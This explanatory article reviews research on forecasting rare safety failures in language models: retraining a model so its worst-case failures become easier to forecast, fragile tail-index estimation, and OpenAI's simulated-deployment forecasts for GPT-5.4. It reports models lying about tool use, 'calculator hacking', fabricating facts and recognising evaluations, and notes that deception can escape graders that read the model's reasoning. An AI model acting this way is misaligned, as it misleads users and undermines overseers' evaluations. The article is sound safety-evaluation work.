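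This probability is 90% when $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, the test has 1,000 queries and 100,000 queries follow. When this happens, the line describes only the ordinary queries, not the riskier ones. In one illustration, a small language model had to keep a password secret. The line predicted a 35% probability that the riskiest prompt would reveal it, but the actual probability was 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. The procedure has four steps:

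1. Split a pool of training queries at random into a small imitation test and a larger imitation deployment.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the imitation test, and forecast the high scores in the imitation deployment.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error of those forecasts.
4. Draw a new split and repeat.

The first version of this training often made models easier to predict by making them riskier. Forecasts tend to be too high, so raising the actual risk reduces the error. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any part of an adjustment that would have raised a query's risk score. They also drew a new split at every step, because with a fixed split the model learned to raise its scores on the specific queries in the imitation test.

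They tried the method on the password task and on a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. In both, they made the risky type so rare that a small test would usually miss it. The table shows the factor by which the squared error of the forecast for the worst case fell. The "correction" rescales and shifts the forecasts using two constants learned from the training cases.

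| Method | Password, 0.6 billion parameters | Password, 8 billion parameters | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | under 20 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Ordinary safety training | under 20 | not tested | 15 |
| Ordinary safety training and correction | under 20 | not tested | 26 |
| Retraining for forecasts | about 60 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Retraining for forecasts and correction | about 75 | 1.7 | 52 |

The result for the larger language model is much weaker. The typical forecast error fell only from a factor of about 12 to a factor of 9, and with three training runs the uncertainty was larger than the improvement. The gain was small partly because the forecasts were better to begin with.

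The large gain on the smaller model is also less useful than it looks. Retraining lowered the worst-case probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, from around 7%. At probabilities that small, it hardly matters whether a forecast is off by a factor of 2 or 50. Ordinary safety training lowered the probability just as far. The new method's practical advantage was that it changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much, by a standard measure of difference.

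The experiment also doesn't show that retraining helps with a failure type nobody has thought of. The researchers tested the model on new passwords, but the rare attacks were the same kind as those in the training pool. A developer has to know about a failure type to include it in the pool, and could then include it in the test too.

### The shape of the tail

A straight line is suitable for only one shape of tail. Statisticians describe the shape with a number called the *tail index*, $\xi$. At $\xi = 0$, the tail falls off exponentially, as the straight line assumes. A positive index means a heavier tail with more extreme values, and a negative one means that there is an upper limit. If $\sigma$ is the scale of the tail above some high threshold, the value that is 100 times rarer than the threshold exceeds it by

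$$\sigma\cdot\frac{100^{\xi}-1}{\xi}$$

The estimated distance is $4.6\sigma$ when $\xi$ is close to zero and $9.4\sigma$ when $\xi$ is 0.28, so a moderate error in $\xi$ can double it.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* reports how easily such errors arise. In the study, four open models continued partial texts, some of which were likely to provoke toxic continuations, and a classifier scored each continuation for toxicity. The search for differences in tail index produced three misleading results.

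In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference had almost disappeared. The pilot data had passed a statistical test of the curve's fit, so passing that test did not show that the sample was large enough.

The toxicity scores also can't exceed 1, and the worst continuations clustered just below that limit. Fitting the curve to the raw scores gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. Using a scale with no upper limit and a higher threshold gave indices between −0.18 and 0.

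Finally, the choice of threshold could create a difference between models. Two models appeared to have different tails at only one of five thresholds, and each model's index varied widely with the threshold.

The study did not test the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, and only some of these problems apply to them. Their score $\psi$ has no upper limit, and they assume that $\xi$ is zero instead of estimating it, but ten scores are far too few to check that assumption. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in $\xi$ between two models requires about 1,570 values above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts each if the threshold marks off the top 5%.

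A tail may also have no single shape. The same study also scored the continuations by how improbable they were under another language model. The standard curve failed the statistical test for every model at all three thresholds tried. The most improbable continuations included stray JavaScript, an end-of-document marker and unnatural instructions. The study suggests that the tail mixed different kinds of text, although it calls this explanation heuristic and gives only three examples. If the explanation is correct, the highest scores in a small test may all come from one kind of text and be a poor guide to another kind that appears only in a larger sample.

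In real conversations, the shape of the tail also depends on what the score measures. Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated from 5,000 to 50,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with early versions of ChatGPT. On average, their forecasts were too high for toxicity and too low for a measure of how improbable the text was.

### Simulated deployment

Developers with access to real conversations can rely less on extrapolation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested new models on users' conversations with earlier ones. The researchers cut each conversation after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next answer, and counted how many answers showed each kind of misbehaviour. They used the resulting rates as forecasts, and after release they counted again in real conversations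 with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tool use. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

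| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three model releases, the forecasts mostly fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two and four others were within a factor of 3.5. Twelve of the 20 were too low.

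The exception was *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. OpenAI forecast 17 cases per million answers, but the actual rate was 352 per million, 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new answers in users' past conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference from the realised rate had to come from the simulation's technical set-up. They measured the effect of using older conversations separately, by comparing GPT-5.4's answers in users' conversations with GPT-5.2 to its answers in users' conversations with GPT-5.4.

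Most of the largest errors arose because the test set-up differed from ChatGPT's. If the set-up had reproduced ChatGPT's technical conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. Tool responses are also hard to reproduce, because they can depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation.

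The change in users' requests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 therefore mattered less than the technical set-up, but the two models were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. Forecasts were worse when the researchers used older conversations. With WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, the average error across models rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The researchers also warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model with new capabilities.

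### Comparison with the previous rate

A developer could instead predict that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. This requires no simulation, and for GPT-5.4 it did about as well overall. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no significant evidence that it was more accurate ($p = 0.66$). Reusing the old rates would have put 13 forecasts within a factor of two, compared with 15 for simulation, but with a worst error of about fivefold instead of 21-fold.

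Simulation did better when behaviour changed more. It predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about these larger changes before release, although nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

Simulation also correctly predicted the direction of large changes in 84% of cases across the three releases. For some behaviours, OpenAI had an older test made of prompts that had previously caused failures. On those behaviours, simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older test in 7.

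OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 only partly before its release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April. The researchers state that they did not look at the actual rates until 21 April. The results for earlier models are retrospective.

Even if the estimated rates are inaccurate, testing a model on real conversations makes it less likely to realise it is being tested and perhaps behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

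### Grading and the limit of detection

OpenAI graded its models with another of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the realised rates, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. If the grader missed half of all cases in both sets, the forecast could match the realised rate while both were half the true rate.

False alarms matter too when behaviours are this rare. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000, which is more than the realised rate of five of the 20 behaviours. The actual false-alarm rate for those five must be lower, but it could still account for many of the recorded cases. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, and the study acknowledges that they may be imperfect. For deceptive behaviour, the grader also read the model's written reasoning, so it might miss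 deception that the reasoning did not reveal.

Outside researchers can run a simulation with WildChat, but they can't recalculate the realised rates without OpenAI's private conversations. They also can't normally read the model's full reasoning. For deceptive and similar behaviours, the average error of the WildChat forecasts was a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

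The researchers also searched the real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that the search could detect behaviours that occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations (about 1 in 35,000). At that rate, a behaviour would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations and would have a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times. The calculation assumes that the search finds every new behaviour that occurs ten times or more. The main evidence for the search's sensitivity is that the same kind of search, applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, would have found calculator hacking before users encountered it.

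A behaviour just below this limit could still occur almost 300 times in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate such rates, but this wouldn't help with a failure that occurs only in kinds of conversation that nobody has had yet.
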